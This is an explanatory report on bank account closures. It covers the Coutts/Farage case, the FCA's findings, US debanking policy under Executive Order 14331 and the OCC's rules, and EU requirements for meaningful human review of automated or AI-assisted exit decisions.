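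Coutts might never have considered closing the account of another client who lost it the same amount of money. In the second phase of its work, Travers Smith recommended a more systematic way of identifying unprofitable customers for possible exit, which implies that Coutts did not have a good one. "Predominantly commercial" may well be a fair description of the committee's deciding reason, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Coutts applied the commercial test to Farage because of his public statements.

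### How far the case concerned financial crime

Coutts did not close the account on financial crime grounds. Staff checked the alleged Russian links and then ticked the box marked "No Financial Crime Risk" in their paper.

AML controls still influenced the result by making Farage a less profitable customer. Coutts treated him as a politically exposed person (PEP), someone whose prominent public role calls for extra checks because of the risk of corruption, and those checks cost money. Travers Smith thought the bank was wrong to renew the PEP label in May 2022, because he had left office. But it found clear evidence that Coutts would otherwise have rated him a high-risk customer and spent roughly as much on monitoring him, so the mistake probably did not change the outcome.

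The café in the earlier examples could lose its account in the same way, and the bank would record the closure as a commercial exit. In Farage's case the mix-up over templates made things worse, because he had cleared the financial crime check but received the letter meant for customers who had not.

### What the committee's deliberation settled

People made this decision. Staff triaged the case twice, wrote a long paper and collected comments, and a committee then discussed it. Staff recommended keeping the customer, but the senior people above them, who had the information and authority to change the result, disagreed and decided to exit him. Human review led to the exit in this case, although discussions of it tend to assume that a person will protect customers from a bad recommendation.

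All that attention did not establish whether the grounds were proper. The minutes mention cost, reputation and corporate values but not how much each counted, so lawyers later had to work that out from documents and witnesses' memories. The bank's risk register did not help, because Coutts had never entered any reputational risk from Farage's views. The first entry about him was made after the exit decision and concerned the risk that he would publicise the decision.

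The reasons also got simpler as they moved up the organisation. The March email called the decision commercial before listing the other factors, and the extract does not mention that staff had recommended keeping him. Rose said she heard in April that Coutts had acted for commercial reasons, and she had not seen the committee papers when she spoke to the BBC. An approver or chief executive who gets only the summary can sincerely repeat a reason the file does not fully support. The same could happen to a reviewer who reads an AI agent's summary instead of the evidence.

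Farage's treatment does not seem to have been typical of Coutts. For the second phase, Travers Smith examined 65 other cases from the two years before July 2023 and found no evidence that the bank had exited anyone for their political views. Purpose was the main reason in one case and a substantial reason in another, but neither case involved political opinions. Even in a random sample, finding none in 65 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.5%. This sample was not random, because the lawyers chose it to cover 12 types of exit and to include the PEPs whose accounts Coutts had closed.

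Coutts handled the paperwork worse than the decisions themselves. More than half of the 65 cases had material faults in the exit letter or in how staff conveyed the decision, and the lawyers saw at least one potential breach of regulatory rules in 13 cases. Bankers and triage staff had little written guidance on when to exit a customer for reasons other than financial crime. The lawyers also thought Coutts had probably broken data protection law in handling a small part of the information it held about Farage's political opinions.

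NatWest promised to keep customers' beliefs and opinions separate from banking decisions, according to The Intermediary's *NatWest Group commits to changes after independent review on Farage account closure*. That promise should stop a committee from writing minutes like those of November 2022, but it may not stop a triage team from referring a customer because of a newspaper article about his opinions.

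### The FCA's search for political closures

In August 2023 the FCA began asking whether other banks had done what Farage accused Coutts of doing. The 34 firms that supplied the closure rates given earlier had recorded "expression of political or any other opinions" as the reason for four closures and the subject of four further complaints. When the FCA followed up, the firms gave other explanations. In most of these cases the main reason was the customer's behaviour, such as racist language towards staff. Eight firms told the FCA they did not close accounts over political views.

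The FCA concluded that the information so far did not suggest banks were closing accounts for political reasons, but it had collected the data in a hurry and promised to check. It reported the results a year later in *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024).

The check began with a pilot at a sample of firms. The FCA wanted files on people whose views might attract attention, in four groups:

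- politicians who count as PEPs
- leaders, former leaders and senior figures of smaller parties
- senior figures in activist groups, lobby groups and campaigning charities
- journalists, commentators and influencers

It planned to find them through the firms' customer lists, their lists of exits for reputational risk, and the papers and minutes of their exit committees.

The FCA found only a few relevant cases in its pilot. The firms had no structured data on politically active people who were not politically exposed persons (PEPs), and said that a manual search would take a lot of time and staff. Some recorded customers' jobs in categories too broad to identify a campaigner or a commentator. Two said they never refused or dropped customers because of reputational risk, so they had no such cases to provide. The FCA saw nothing in the files it read to suggest that a firm had acted because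 of a customer's political beliefs. It decided that extending the pilot to more firms was unlikely to make things clearer.

Instead, the FCA asked a senior manager at each firm to sign an attestation. It stated that the manager was confident the firm had not refused, suspended or closed accounts because of customers' political beliefs or lawfully expressed views, and that the firm's systems justified that confidence. Signing gives a named person a reason to check, but the managers had to rely on the same records that had just proved inadequate for the FCA's own search. The FCA does not appear to have published the results.

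The FCA also read a sample of refusals and closures that firms had attributed to reputational risk, to check whether any were made because of the customer's politics. Several files showed that staff knew the customer's politics, but in each case the FCA accepted, from the records and from talking to the firm, that this was not the reason for the decision.

These findings are decent evidence that banks were not commonly and openly closing accounts over politics. If they had been, some trace would probably have turned up in the committee papers or in more than four complaints. The findings are much weaker evidence about whether customers' opinions contributed to closures made mainly for other reasons. The FCA acknowledged that poor records limited its conclusion, and some files were missing or too brief to explain the decision. The 2023 exercise also considered only the primary reason for each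 closure, so it would not have counted a case in which a customer's opinions were the second reason.

Farage's own case, a well-known suspected political exit, might not have changed the FCA's conclusion. Coutts called it a commercial exit and had not yet closed the accounts, so a return listing closures by main reason would have missed it. The 2024 pilot might have caught it by looking at committee minutes, if Coutts was among the firms. But those minutes contain a sentence denying that the decision was political, and a reviewer who relied on the records and the firm's explanation could reasonably have accepted that denial.

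### Reputational risk and vague financial crime concerns

The FCA was much more critical of how firms used reputational risk. Some firms clearly explained how a customer could damage their reputation. In many files, though, the reason was unclear, or the firm was really worried about something else, such as staff safety. The FCA could not see why a spent conviction for a non-violent offence should harm a bank's reputation. Firms invariably lacked clear internal guidance on when they could base a decision on reputational risk, and staff at the same firm applied the idea inconsistently.

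Another common reason was what the FCA called "non-specific financial crime concerns". Some firms had a general worry about a type of customer, and others objected to the cost of enhanced due diligence. Firms treated pawnbrokers, defence companies and adult entertainment businesses, among others, as higher risk or ruled them out altogether.

These concerns probably matter more for ordinary customers than political closures do. Financial crime is one of the two most common reasons for closing an account, and few people will argue with a bank that invokes it. A phrase like "outside our financial crime risk appetite" can cover a specific suspicion, a dislike of the customer's whole trade or a calculation about cost, and the person approving the closure may not know which.

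### Reasonable and properly considered grounds

In response, the FCA said it expects firms to base decisions to refuse or close accounts on "reasonable and properly considered grounds". This standard rests mainly on the Consumer Duty, which also requires firms to act in good faith and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives.

Any reasonable concern about financial crime counts as a proper ground. Policies that let staff reject people for reasons that look "spurious, speculative or unfairly biased" are unlikely to comply. Firms must also keep their financial crime controls proportionate to the risks they have identified and must not treat every customer in a category alike. A bank that cites reputational risk should be able to satisfy itself that the customer posed a material risk to its business, under a definition that its staff understand. It should record the reasons for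 these decisions and train the people who make them.

Suppose the café's bank asks twice about the £40,000 that arrived from strangers and left the same day, gets no answer and decides to close the account. Those grounds are specific, and someone has considered them. If the file contains only the words "cash-intensive business, high risk", the bank has described a type of business but has not shown that it considered this café.

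The standard is difficult to apply when a bank cites cost. The FCA also states that, except for basic bank accounts, a firm may drop a customer it considers uneconomical to keep. A bank that could not justify dropping the café for being a café might therefore justify it on cost. That is a real reason, and a small bank may have no better option, but the cost depends partly on how many alerts the bank's own monitoring software raises. A reviewer applying the standard seriously would have to check whether the alerts were any good before accepting the cost of investigating them as a reason to drop the café.

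The FCA chose not to prescribe which reasons are acceptable or what procedure firms must follow, because it thought that would be disproportionate. The Duty protects only consumers, very small businesses and charities with a turnover below £1 million, so it does not cover a medium-sized manufacturer. All the files the FCA reviewed dated from before the Duty came into force, so the 2024 report contains no decisions that the FCA judged under the new rules.

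Banks may not refuse someone a basic bank account because of reputational risk, so the FCA expects that customers who lose an account purely for that reason will probably qualify for a basic one if they have no other account.

In its 2024 report, the FCA said that firms that screen account applications automatically should monitor those systems for worse outcomes among particular groups, but it did not spell out an equivalent expectation for systems that recommend closing accounts. The general standard still covers those closures because it concerns the grounds for the decision, regardless of who or what drafted them.

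### What the FCA has done since

The FCA has returned to account access several times but has not repeated its search for politically motivated closures. Its *Retail Banking Regulatory Priorities* (2026) puts access to cash and essential banking services first among its priorities. The 2024 report had criticised firms for not telling people about basic bank accounts, and nearly two years later mystery shopping on these accounts produced the poor results described earlier. The FCA has demanded urgent and measurable improvements from all nine providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

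Ministers have mostly left the matter to the regulator. In April 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the government expected firms to consider the FCA's findings, and that no company should lose access to banking solely because it works in defence (Parallel Parliament's *Online Challenger Banks Debate* (2026)).

In October 2026, the FCA reported on smaller defence companies' dealings with banks. Greg Sachrajda, its head of department for retail banking, said it had found "friction and delay rather than widespread exclusion", as quoted in EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Finds Banking Delays for Defense SMEs, Not Broad Exclusion*. The companies' trade group, ADS, had told MPs in March that "debanking still goes on". The FCA's review gave no refusal rate or typical waiting time, so it can't settle that disagreement. The FCA accepted that banks may weigh reputation, environmental and social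 factors and their own commercial strategy alongside financial crime, and it asked them to fit their checks to what each company actually does. It created no new obligations, but it has written to banks that serve small businesses and will follow up through its ordinary supervision.

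## US debanking politics and the grounds banks may now use

Conservative and religious groups, gun makers and crypto companies in the United States had complained about political account closures for years, whereas the British argument grew out of one customer's case. In August 2025, President Donald Trump made it federal policy to end politically motivated closures. The rules that followed restrict bank regulators. Banks remain largely free to choose their customers, although the regulator of the largest banks has publicly attacked how those banks used that freedom.

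### How account closures became a political issue

Some of the complaints were about the government. In 2014, staff of a House of Representatives committee published a report on Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department campaign that critics said pressed banks to drop lawful but unpopular businesses. In 2025, staff of another House committee published a report that used the name "Operation Choke Point 2.0" for what they saw as the Biden administration's debanking of digital assets. The Federal Register (2026) notice of a new banking rule cites both reports.

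Other complaints were about the banks. *Capital One and JPMorgan bet that fighting Trump may be safer* (Anand and Stempel, 2026) describes years of Republican accusations that "woke" Wall Street banks cut off religious and conservative groups, fossil-fuel companies and gunmakers. The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on the issue, "Investigating the Real Impacts of Debanking in America", on 5 February 2025. The committee's Democratic staff supplemented the hearing with an analysis of complaints to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

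Trump's executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025) also complains that, after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the government suggested that banks flag customers without specific evidence of a crime if their payments related to the outdoor retailers Cabela's and Bass Pro Shop or contained words like "Trump" or "MAGA". A bank that built those terms into its financial crime monitoring would make political expression an input to the risk score, and an analyst who saw only the score might never notice.

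### What Executive Order 14331 requires

Trump signed the order on 7 August 2025. It defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as an act by a bank or other financial firm that restricts someone's access to accounts, loans or other services, or worsens the terms, for one of these reasons:

- the person's political or religious beliefs
- lawful business activities that the firm "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons"

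The definition covers would-be customers as well as existing ones, and account restrictions as well as closures. Whether it applies depends on the bank's reason. It excludes closing an account because the deposits look like laundering, whatever the customer's politics, and closing a gun shop's account because it loses money. If a bank has no objection to guns but fears bad publicity, it isn't clear whether that fear is a political reason.

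The order gave officials the following tasks.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Administration (SBA) | Tell lenders whose loans it guarantees to find customers they debanked in breach of SBA rules, and offer to take them back | Notice by 6 October 2025; lenders to act by 5 December |
| Bank regulators | Find firms whose past or current policies encourage politicised debanking, and take remedial action | 5 December 2025 |
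| Bank regulators | Remove reputational risk from their guidance and examiners' manuals | 3 February 2026 |
| Bank regulators | Search complaints for unlawful religious debanking and refer cases to the Attorney General where a bank does not comply | 3 February 2026 |
| Treasury Secretary | Develop a strategy, including possible legislation | 3 February 2026 |

Regulators can fine a bank only if it has broken an existing law, and those laws cover less than the order's definition of debanking. For example, the order cites the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans religious discrimination in credit transactions, but a current account is not usually credit. The order also gives customers no right they can enforce in court.

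### What the Comptroller found at nine banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the Treasury that supervises national banks, examined the nine largest banks it supervises: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citibank, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank, Capital One, PNC, TD Bank and BMO. It published preliminary findings in December 2025 (OCC, 2025). The OCC was reviewing thousands of documents from 2020 to 2025, but the findings concern the banks' policies between 2020 and 2023 and list nine sectors.

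| Sector | How common the restrictions were | Reasons in the banks' documents |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic oil and gas | Most banks | Climate commitments |
| Coal mining and coal power | Most banks | Protests, headlines and the bank's mission |
| Firearms | Several banks | "Polarized" opinion and links to gun violence |
| Private prisons | Most banks | Profit from incarceration and immigrant detention |
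| Payday lending, debt collection and repossession | Not stated | Aggressive collection and harm to people on low incomes |
| Tobacco and e-cigarettes | Many banks | Negative media coverage and activists' attention |
| Adult entertainment | Business lines within some banks | None quoted |
| Political action committees and parties | Several banks | None quoted |
| Digital assets | Many banks | Often financial crime |

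In a news release on 10 December, OCC (2025) concluded that all nine banks had made "inappropriate distinctions" among customers on the basis of lawful business activities. These distinctions took several forms. Some banks refused to finance new coal mines, and some would not serve companies that earned more than a certain share of their revenue from coal. One would deal with gun makers and retailers only if they met the bank's own view of best practice in selling firearms. Others required extra approval before serving a customer.

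The findings are good evidence that these policies existed, since the OCC quotes them and the banks had published some of them. They are much weaker evidence about account closures, because the OCC described no individual customer who had lost an account and gave no count of closures or of applications that reviewers turned down. Many of the restrictions concerned financing. A company that cannot borrow for a new coal mine is harmed, but it can still pay its staff, unlike a business that has lost its only account. The OCC said it was still assessing how banks had applied the policies and reading complaints.

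### When extra review counts as a restriction

The OCC's definition of a restriction included "requiring escalated reviews and approvals before providing access to financial services". This is awkward for anyone who wants more human review, because the usual way to get a difficult case properly considered is to send it to someone more senior.

The OCC has a point, though, because a long delay can have the same effect as a refusal. If a hardware shop gets an account in a week while a gun shop waits three months for a committee to meet, the gun shop's owner may give up, and the bank can then say that it never refused a gun shop. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026) reported that Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller, later complained of "procedural frictions that achieved the same result as a practical matter".

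The OCC also objected to policies that sent individuals for heightened review because of bad press. One bank wanted staff to escalate relationships that could cause negative news coverage. Coutts referred Farage to its reputational risk committee for much the same reason, so an American bank with that process would have drawn the same criticism even if the committee had accepted the staff recommendation to keep him as a customer.

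A bank doesn't have to respond by escalating fewer cases, which would leave more decisions to junior analysts or to whoever approves an AI agent's draft. The OCC criticised reviews that began because of a customer's industry or press coverage, and customers mostly had to pass them to get a service. A second review of every proposed exit gives customers another chance to stay, and the OCC's findings contain no objection to that. The order's standard, that decisions rest on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses", is hard to meet unless somebody looks at the individual.

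### The October 2026 report

The OCC published another report on 14 October 2026, covering 2020 to September 2025. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), the OCC found that all nine banks had policies that may have led them to deny or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business. The OCC blamed broad reputational risk policies that lacked clear standards or objective criteria. The FCA made a similar criticism of British firms in 2024 but did not conclude that the decisions were politically motivated.

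Gould went further than that finding, calling the report "irrefutable evidence" that the banks had "denied, debanked and discriminated against customers". A policy that may have led to denials does not prove that any occurred, but the report does seem to cover more than policies. Law360's *OCC Says Big Banks Cut Off Customers Over Reputation Risk* describes it as finding numerous instances of customers who were "disadvantaged" because of their ideological views. CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* and Compliance Week's *OCC report on ‘debanking’ at nine largest US banks claims reputation risk* (2026) describe the banks' conduct more bluntly, as dropping customers and denying services. The difference matters because a "disadvantaged" customer may have waited longer for a loan without losing an account.

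At a press conference in Kentucky with Congressman Andy Barr, Gould described a bank that refused to help a firearms business list on the stock market because the company's policies on lawful gun sales did not match the bank's standards. In this case, a bank's view of a lawful business affected the outcome, but very few businesses ever need that investment banking service.

### The 2026 rules on reputational risk

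On 10 April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, published a final rule that took effect on 9 June. It bars the two agencies from criticising or penalising a bank over reputational risk. They also may not require, instruct or encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's political, social, cultural or religious views or constitutionally protected speech, or solely because the customer runs a lawful but politically disfavoured business that seems to carry reputational risk.

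The rule defines reputational risk as the risk that a bank's conduct could harm public perception of it for reasons "not clearly and directly related" to its financial or operational condition. Examiners can therefore still consider the risk of a bank run or a cyberattack. The prohibition also covers informal pressure, including a single examiner's spoken remarks. This is sensible, because an examiner can press a bank to drop a customer without putting anything in writing.

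The agencies argued mainly that nobody could measure reputational risk objectively. The OCC also found that its ratings for this risk did not help predict bank failures once it accounted for its standard ratings of a bank's condition. These are reasonable grounds for dropping the ratings, but neither point shows whether supervisors caused banks to close accounts. When commenters objected that the agencies had too little evidence that supervisors had done so, the agencies replied that the potential for misuse supported the change.

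Other regulators have taken similar steps. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) published a parallel rule on 25 June, which has been in force since 27 July (Federal Register, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed its own version in February (Federal Reserve, 2026). In June, it announced that the bank regulators had deleted the term "reputation risk" from several joint documents (Federal Reserve, *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk*, 2026), which is a smaller step than making a rule.

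None of this tells a bank whom to serve. The NCUA described its rule as an internal agency policy that imposes no new requirements on the 4,370 credit unions it covers, and affirmed that they can enter and leave relationships as their member-owners see fit, within the law. Commenters on the April rule asked the OCC and FDIC to go much further:

- forbid banks from dropping customers over reputation on their own initiative
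- make banks give written notice and reasons
- let former customers see why they lost an account and correct mistakes
- make banks report all terminations of deposit accounts, so that the agencies could publish annual figures

The agencies turned all of these down as outside the scope of a rule about their own conduct. The rule therefore gave American customers nothing like the 90 days' notice and specific explanation that British rules have required since the same month.

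Banks still have reasons to take the policy seriously. The OCC considers a bank's debanking record when it decides licensing applications and when it rates how well the bank serves its local communities under the Community Reinvestment Act. It also "strongly encourages" banks to follow the order, and a bank seeking approval for a merger may treat that encouragement much like a rule.

### The room left for financial crime exits

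Thiruchelvam (2026), in *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say ‘no’, safely*, calls the ability to turn a customer away a basic risk management tool that has become politically contested. The April rule still lets banks turn customers away over financial crime risk. It does not affect sanctions, the reporting of suspicious activity or the duty to guard against fraud. Examiners can still criticise a bank for weak AML controls, but they may not use AML as a pretext. The agencies included this warning because AML supervision is so broad that examiners could use it to bring reputational risk back indirectly.

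The table below is a rough guide to the grounds on which a large national bank can now close an account. Some of the entries depend more on the OCC's attitude than on any binding rule.

| Ground for exit | Position |
|---|---|
| Sanctions | The law can still require the bank to act |
| Suspicious payments that the customer cannot explain | Strong, if the file contains the evidence |
| Cost of monitoring | Generally lawful, but suspect if the bank applies it only to industries it dislikes |
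| The customer's whole industry | The OCC has criticised this, sometimes even where banks cited financial crime |
| Bad press | The OCC has criticised even extra review on this ground |
| Political or religious beliefs | Against the policy in the order, and in some cases already illegal |

The digital asset policies show that citing financial crime does not protect a blanket restriction. Banks often gave that reason, and the OCC still put the sector on its list, without arguing that the reason was false. A bank closing a crypto exchange's account could defend the decision more easily if it could cite something specific about that exchange, such as its failure to identify the people behind large transfers. The FCA's standard for British banks also supports basing closures on facts about the individual customer.

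### Political bias, supervisory pressure or AML incentives

The strongest evidence for political bias is what the banks wrote. One restricted industries whose activities, "while not illegal, are contrary to [the bank's] values". Another singled out sectors under "heightened media, activist, or political scrutiny". That language is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of AML law, and many of the environmental policies were public commitments. But the restricted customers also include payday lenders, adult entertainment and political parties in general, which looks more like fear of controversy than loyalty to one side. That fear can still produce politically uneven results if one side is better at generating bad publicity. A commenter on the April rule warned of a related "economic heckler's veto", in which a powerful customer or investor could press a bank to stop serving certain businesses.

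Supervisory pressure could produce the same decisions without any bias at the bank. The OCC made reputational risk one of its nine categories of supervision in 1995, and it now admits that regulators could not clearly explain how to measure it. A bank that faces a vague test with serious consequences has good reason to drop any customer an examiner might dislike. Pressure of this kind would leave few written orders, so a lack of them is little evidence against it. The OCC and FDIC concede that their approach could lead staff to encourage restrictions based on personal views, and Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed had heard "troubling cases" of such pressure. These admissions are weaker evidence than a regulator's admissions usually are, because officials are largely criticising past practice that the president had already blamed.

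The AML explanation does not depend on biased bankers or overbearing examiners. Monitoring software flags many innocent people, SARs accumulate, and keeping a doubtful customer costs a bank more than losing one. The bank cannot reveal a SAR and often gives no reason for the closure, although regulators clarified in September 2026 that it can discuss more than many banks had assumed. Customers then have to guess the reason, and those with controversial politics or businesses may suspect that these are why they lost their accounts. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the order, accepts part of this account. Its *RECAP* (2025) argues that outdated AML rules make innocuous transactions look criminal and often force banks to close accounts. But secrecy would also protect a biased bank, and AML incentives do not explain why banks refused to finance coal mines.

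The number of consumer complaints does not show which of these explanations is right. The OCC said it was searching nearly 100,000 complaints, from its own database and elsewhere, for potential instances of debanking. Reuters describes the OCC as investigating about 100,000 debanking complaints, but the figure counts the complaints being searched, not political closures. The April notice mentions the Democratic staff's CFPB analysis alongside the congressional reports on both Choke Points, but the agencies based their case on the potential for misuse and did not estimate how often it happened.

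It would be hard to establish a bank's motive even by reading every complaint carefully. Suppose the café owner is also a well-known local campaigner. If the £40,000 week caused the closure and the letter gave no reason, the owner might sincerely but wrongly blame politics. If a newspaper article about the campaign had started the review instead, the owner might never find out, and might complain only about the missed direct debits. A search for political words would count the first complaint and miss the second. A bank's own labels can also mislead. In Britain, most of the few closures that firms had recorded as being about opinions turned out to concern behaviour.

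It would be more informative to match complaints with the banks' files and check what set off each review, when the financial crime concern first appeared and whether similar customers kept their accounts. Outside researchers lack the OCC's power to demand those records.

JPMorgan says it does not close accounts on political grounds. In December 2025, the OCC complained that some banks still insisted they had not engaged in debanking, even though they had publicly announced many of the policies in question. The banks and the OCC could both be right, because a bank may use "debanking" to mean closing accounts for political reasons, while the OCC uses it for any restriction on a lawful industry, including requiring an extra approval.

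Reputation and corporate values clearly influenced lending to some industries, because the banks' documents give those as the reasons. When a bank closes an ordinary account without explanation, AML incentives and secrecy seem the more likely cause, since they are known to operate on a large scale and there is still little evidence of closures for political reasons. Supervisory pressure may well have contributed to both kinds of decision.

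### The Trump lawsuits

Two lawsuits could test whether these explanations hold for individual accounts. In March 2025 Eric Trump and the Trump Organization sued Capital One, which had closed more than 300 of their accounts in 2021. Cushing (2026), quoting NPR, puts the number at about 385, including accounts for a winery and a golf course developer. The plaintiffs want damages and a declaration that the closures were political.

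In July 2026 Capital One told a federal court in Florida that it had closed Trump-affiliated accounts after a review by its anti-money laundering (AML) team. The bank has not accused Trump or his businesses of money laundering. Law360's *Capital One Cites AML Risks In Closing Trump's Accounts* reports the bank's argument that documents the plaintiffs attached to their complaint show AML concerns. The Jerusalem Post's *Capital One denies closing Trump-affiliated accounts over Jan. 6 riots* reports that the bank denies the Capitol riot was the reason and wants the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would stop the plaintiffs from filing it again.

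The Trump plaintiffs call the AML review a pretext that Capital One invented afterwards. They say the bank surveilled the businesses and closed the accounts "for no reason other than politics", according to Law360's *Trump Says Capital One Accounts Case Shouldn't Be Tossed*. By 10 September 2026 a judge had dismissed two versions of the complaint but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it.

The two accounts could both be partly true. Publicity after the riot could have prompted a review that then found genuine AML concerns, much as press reports led Coutts to review Farage before it weighed his profitability. Records from 2021, especially a dated note of what started the review and who approved the closures, would be far better evidence than either side's explanation five years later.

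Trump sued JPMorgan and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, in January 2026, accusing them of closing his accounts to promote a "woke" agenda. He wants at least $5 billion and a declaration that the bank acted unlawfully. JPMorgan calls the suit meritless, and the case was still going in September.

Both cases may end without revealing why the banks closed the accounts. Both banks rely on customer agreements that give them broad discretion, and several legal experts told Anand and Stempel that the law generally favours banks on this point. If a judge agrees that the contract allowed a closure, the bank may not have to prove its reason. A settlement would also leave the reason unresolved, and it might encourage other former customers to sue. Law360's *Trump's Capital One Suit Tests Vast Debanking Powers* cites experts who regard the Capital One suit as a test of banks' power to close accounts,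 which they say has been "devastating" for companies and law firms that lost accounts over opaque compliance concerns. The Justice Department is also investigating debanking allegations.

### Bills in Congress

A later president could revoke the executive order, so AFPI wants Congress to write its terms into law. Two Republican bills from 2025 would cover different parts of the order. Senator Tim Scott's Financial Integrity and Regulation Management Act would stop regulators from using reputational risk in supervision, much as the April rule does. It would give little direct help to a customer whose account was closed, because it governs what examiners may tell the bank. Senator Kevin Cramer's Fair Access to Banking Act would restrict the reasons for which large banks can refuse service and let customers sue, so a bank might have to defend its reasons in court.

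## When the law requires a person to decide

American rules cover the grounds for closing an account but do not require a person to review the decision. From 10 July 2027, a new EU regulation will require meaningful human intervention in closures that involve automated or AI processes. Until then, EU customers depend on general data protection law, which restricts decisions made entirely by software. The UK relaxed its version of that law in February 2026.

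### The EU rule on automated exits

Article 76(5) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), its new AML law, allows banks to make decisions using automated processes or "processes involving AI systems". It sets three conditions:

1. The systems may process only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence.
2. Any decision to accept, refuse or exit a customer must be subject to "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision. So must a decision about a one-off transaction, or one that changes how much due diligence a customer undergoes.
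3. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and may challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report.

The rule applies broadly because it covers "processes involving AI systems". If an AI agent gathers the evidence and drafts the recommendation, the rule still applies when an analyst signs at the end, and that signature has to amount to meaningful intervention.

Confirming an agent's facts does not establish that its recommendation is appropriate. Suppose the café in the earlier examples were in Dublin, and an agent recommended an exit because of the café's €40,000 week. A reviewer could confirm that the payments happened, but whether an exit is appropriate depends on other things, such as whether anyone asked the owner about the money.

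The second condition also applies well before an exit. If an EU bank used a model to re-rate customers as high-risk, as in the Hong Kong project described earlier, and the new ratings led to enhanced due diligence, each of those changes would need meaningful human intervention. But the condition does not mention restricting or suspending an existing account. A bank could let software freeze the Dublin café's account without breaching the condition, although a freeze, like an exit, can stop the owner from paying staff.

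The limit on data could affect how banks build their agents. The due diligence chapter covers areas such as identity, the purpose of the account and transaction monitoring. Suspicion reports and information that banks share in formal partnerships come under a different chapter. On a strict reading, an agent could not use earlier suspicion reports about a customer as evidence for closing an account. Banks might argue that those reports had already shaped the customer's risk profile, which is part of due diligence, and the text doesn't settle the question.

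Other parts of the regulation address errors that an agent could make:

- A bank that processes data about criminal offences must have procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. An agent that treats an old report of an arrest as proof of guilt would fail this test.
- A bank may not exit a customer because of information from a partnership without assessing that information itself. It must also record where the information came from.
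- Partnership members may share information generated by AI only if the process had adequate human oversight.
- Banks must keep a record of each assessment of suspicious activity, even if they decide not to report it.

The last of these differs from the American guidance of October 2025, under which banks need not document a decision not to file.

### What the exception for suspicion reports covers

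The exception seems better read narrowly, as covering the suspicion report but not the bank's decision to close the account. The third condition gives rights over that decision, and reporting to the authorities is a separate act. On this reading, the Dublin owner could challenge the closure but not the report. A bank might argue for a broader reading, in which any closure connected with a suspicion report is "in relation to" it, so the customer can neither get an explanation nor challenge the decision.

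Even on the narrow reading, the bank may be able to tell the customer little about why it closed the account. Article 73 forbids staff from revealing to a customer that the bank has filed a report or assessed transactions for suspicion, and that assessment may have been the only reason for the closure.

The exception does not apply to human intervention, which the bank must still provide when it has reported the customer. Human intervention matters most in these cases because the customer can't correct an accusation they don't know about, and the reviewer may be the only person able to notice a mistake before the account closes.

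### Who will define meaningful intervention

The regulation doesn't define the phrase. It requires the EU's new Authority for Anti-Money Laundering (AMLA) to write guidelines on other subjects, including indicators of suspicious activity, but Article 76 contains no such requirement. Some of AMLA's other work may help indirectly. Arendt's *Regulation on prevention of use of financial system for ML/TF purposes (AMLR)*, a law firm's calendar of deadlines, lists guidelines due in July 2026 that deal partly with how many staff banks assign to compliance, which could affect how long a reviewer has for each case. AMLA also published draft standards in February 2026. Its *Preamble Recitals* (2026) describes their purpose as setting common parameters for due diligence, which is less specific than explaining what a reviewer of an account closure has to do.

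For now, the best guide is data protection law, where courts and regulators have argued over similar wording for years. Meelo, which sells identity-checking software, summarises the European guidelines as requiring a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. The person also needs to see the evidence in the file, not only the agent's summary of it.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case that closely resembles an account closure. Uber had cut off several drivers for suspected fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. Like bank customers whose accounts are closed, the drivers had lost access to something they needed for their work because of a suspicion that software had helped to raise.

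### What Article 22 of the GDPR already requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing an account ends a contract and can leave a person unable to pay rent, so it almost certainly has such effects.

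The article has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank relying on contract or consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Legal authorisation is probably a bank's best argument, because closing an account seems unlikely to be necessary to perform the contract for that account, and few customers would consent to it.

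A decision with real human involvement falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, so the customer loses that article's right to contest it. The AML regulation instead requires the bank to involve a person and still lets the customer challenge the result. The GDPR rule gives banks a reason to claim that a person was involved, and a customer who has received only a two-line letter cannot easily check that claim.

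### When a recommendation is itself the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score, and maintained that the bank had made the decision. The CJEU rejected that argument. A bank that gets an exit recommendation from an agent will naturally make a similar argument, that the agent only recommends and an analyst decides.

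The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The law firm Noerr explains that the Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The Court relied on the fact that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the customer, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how the score worked.

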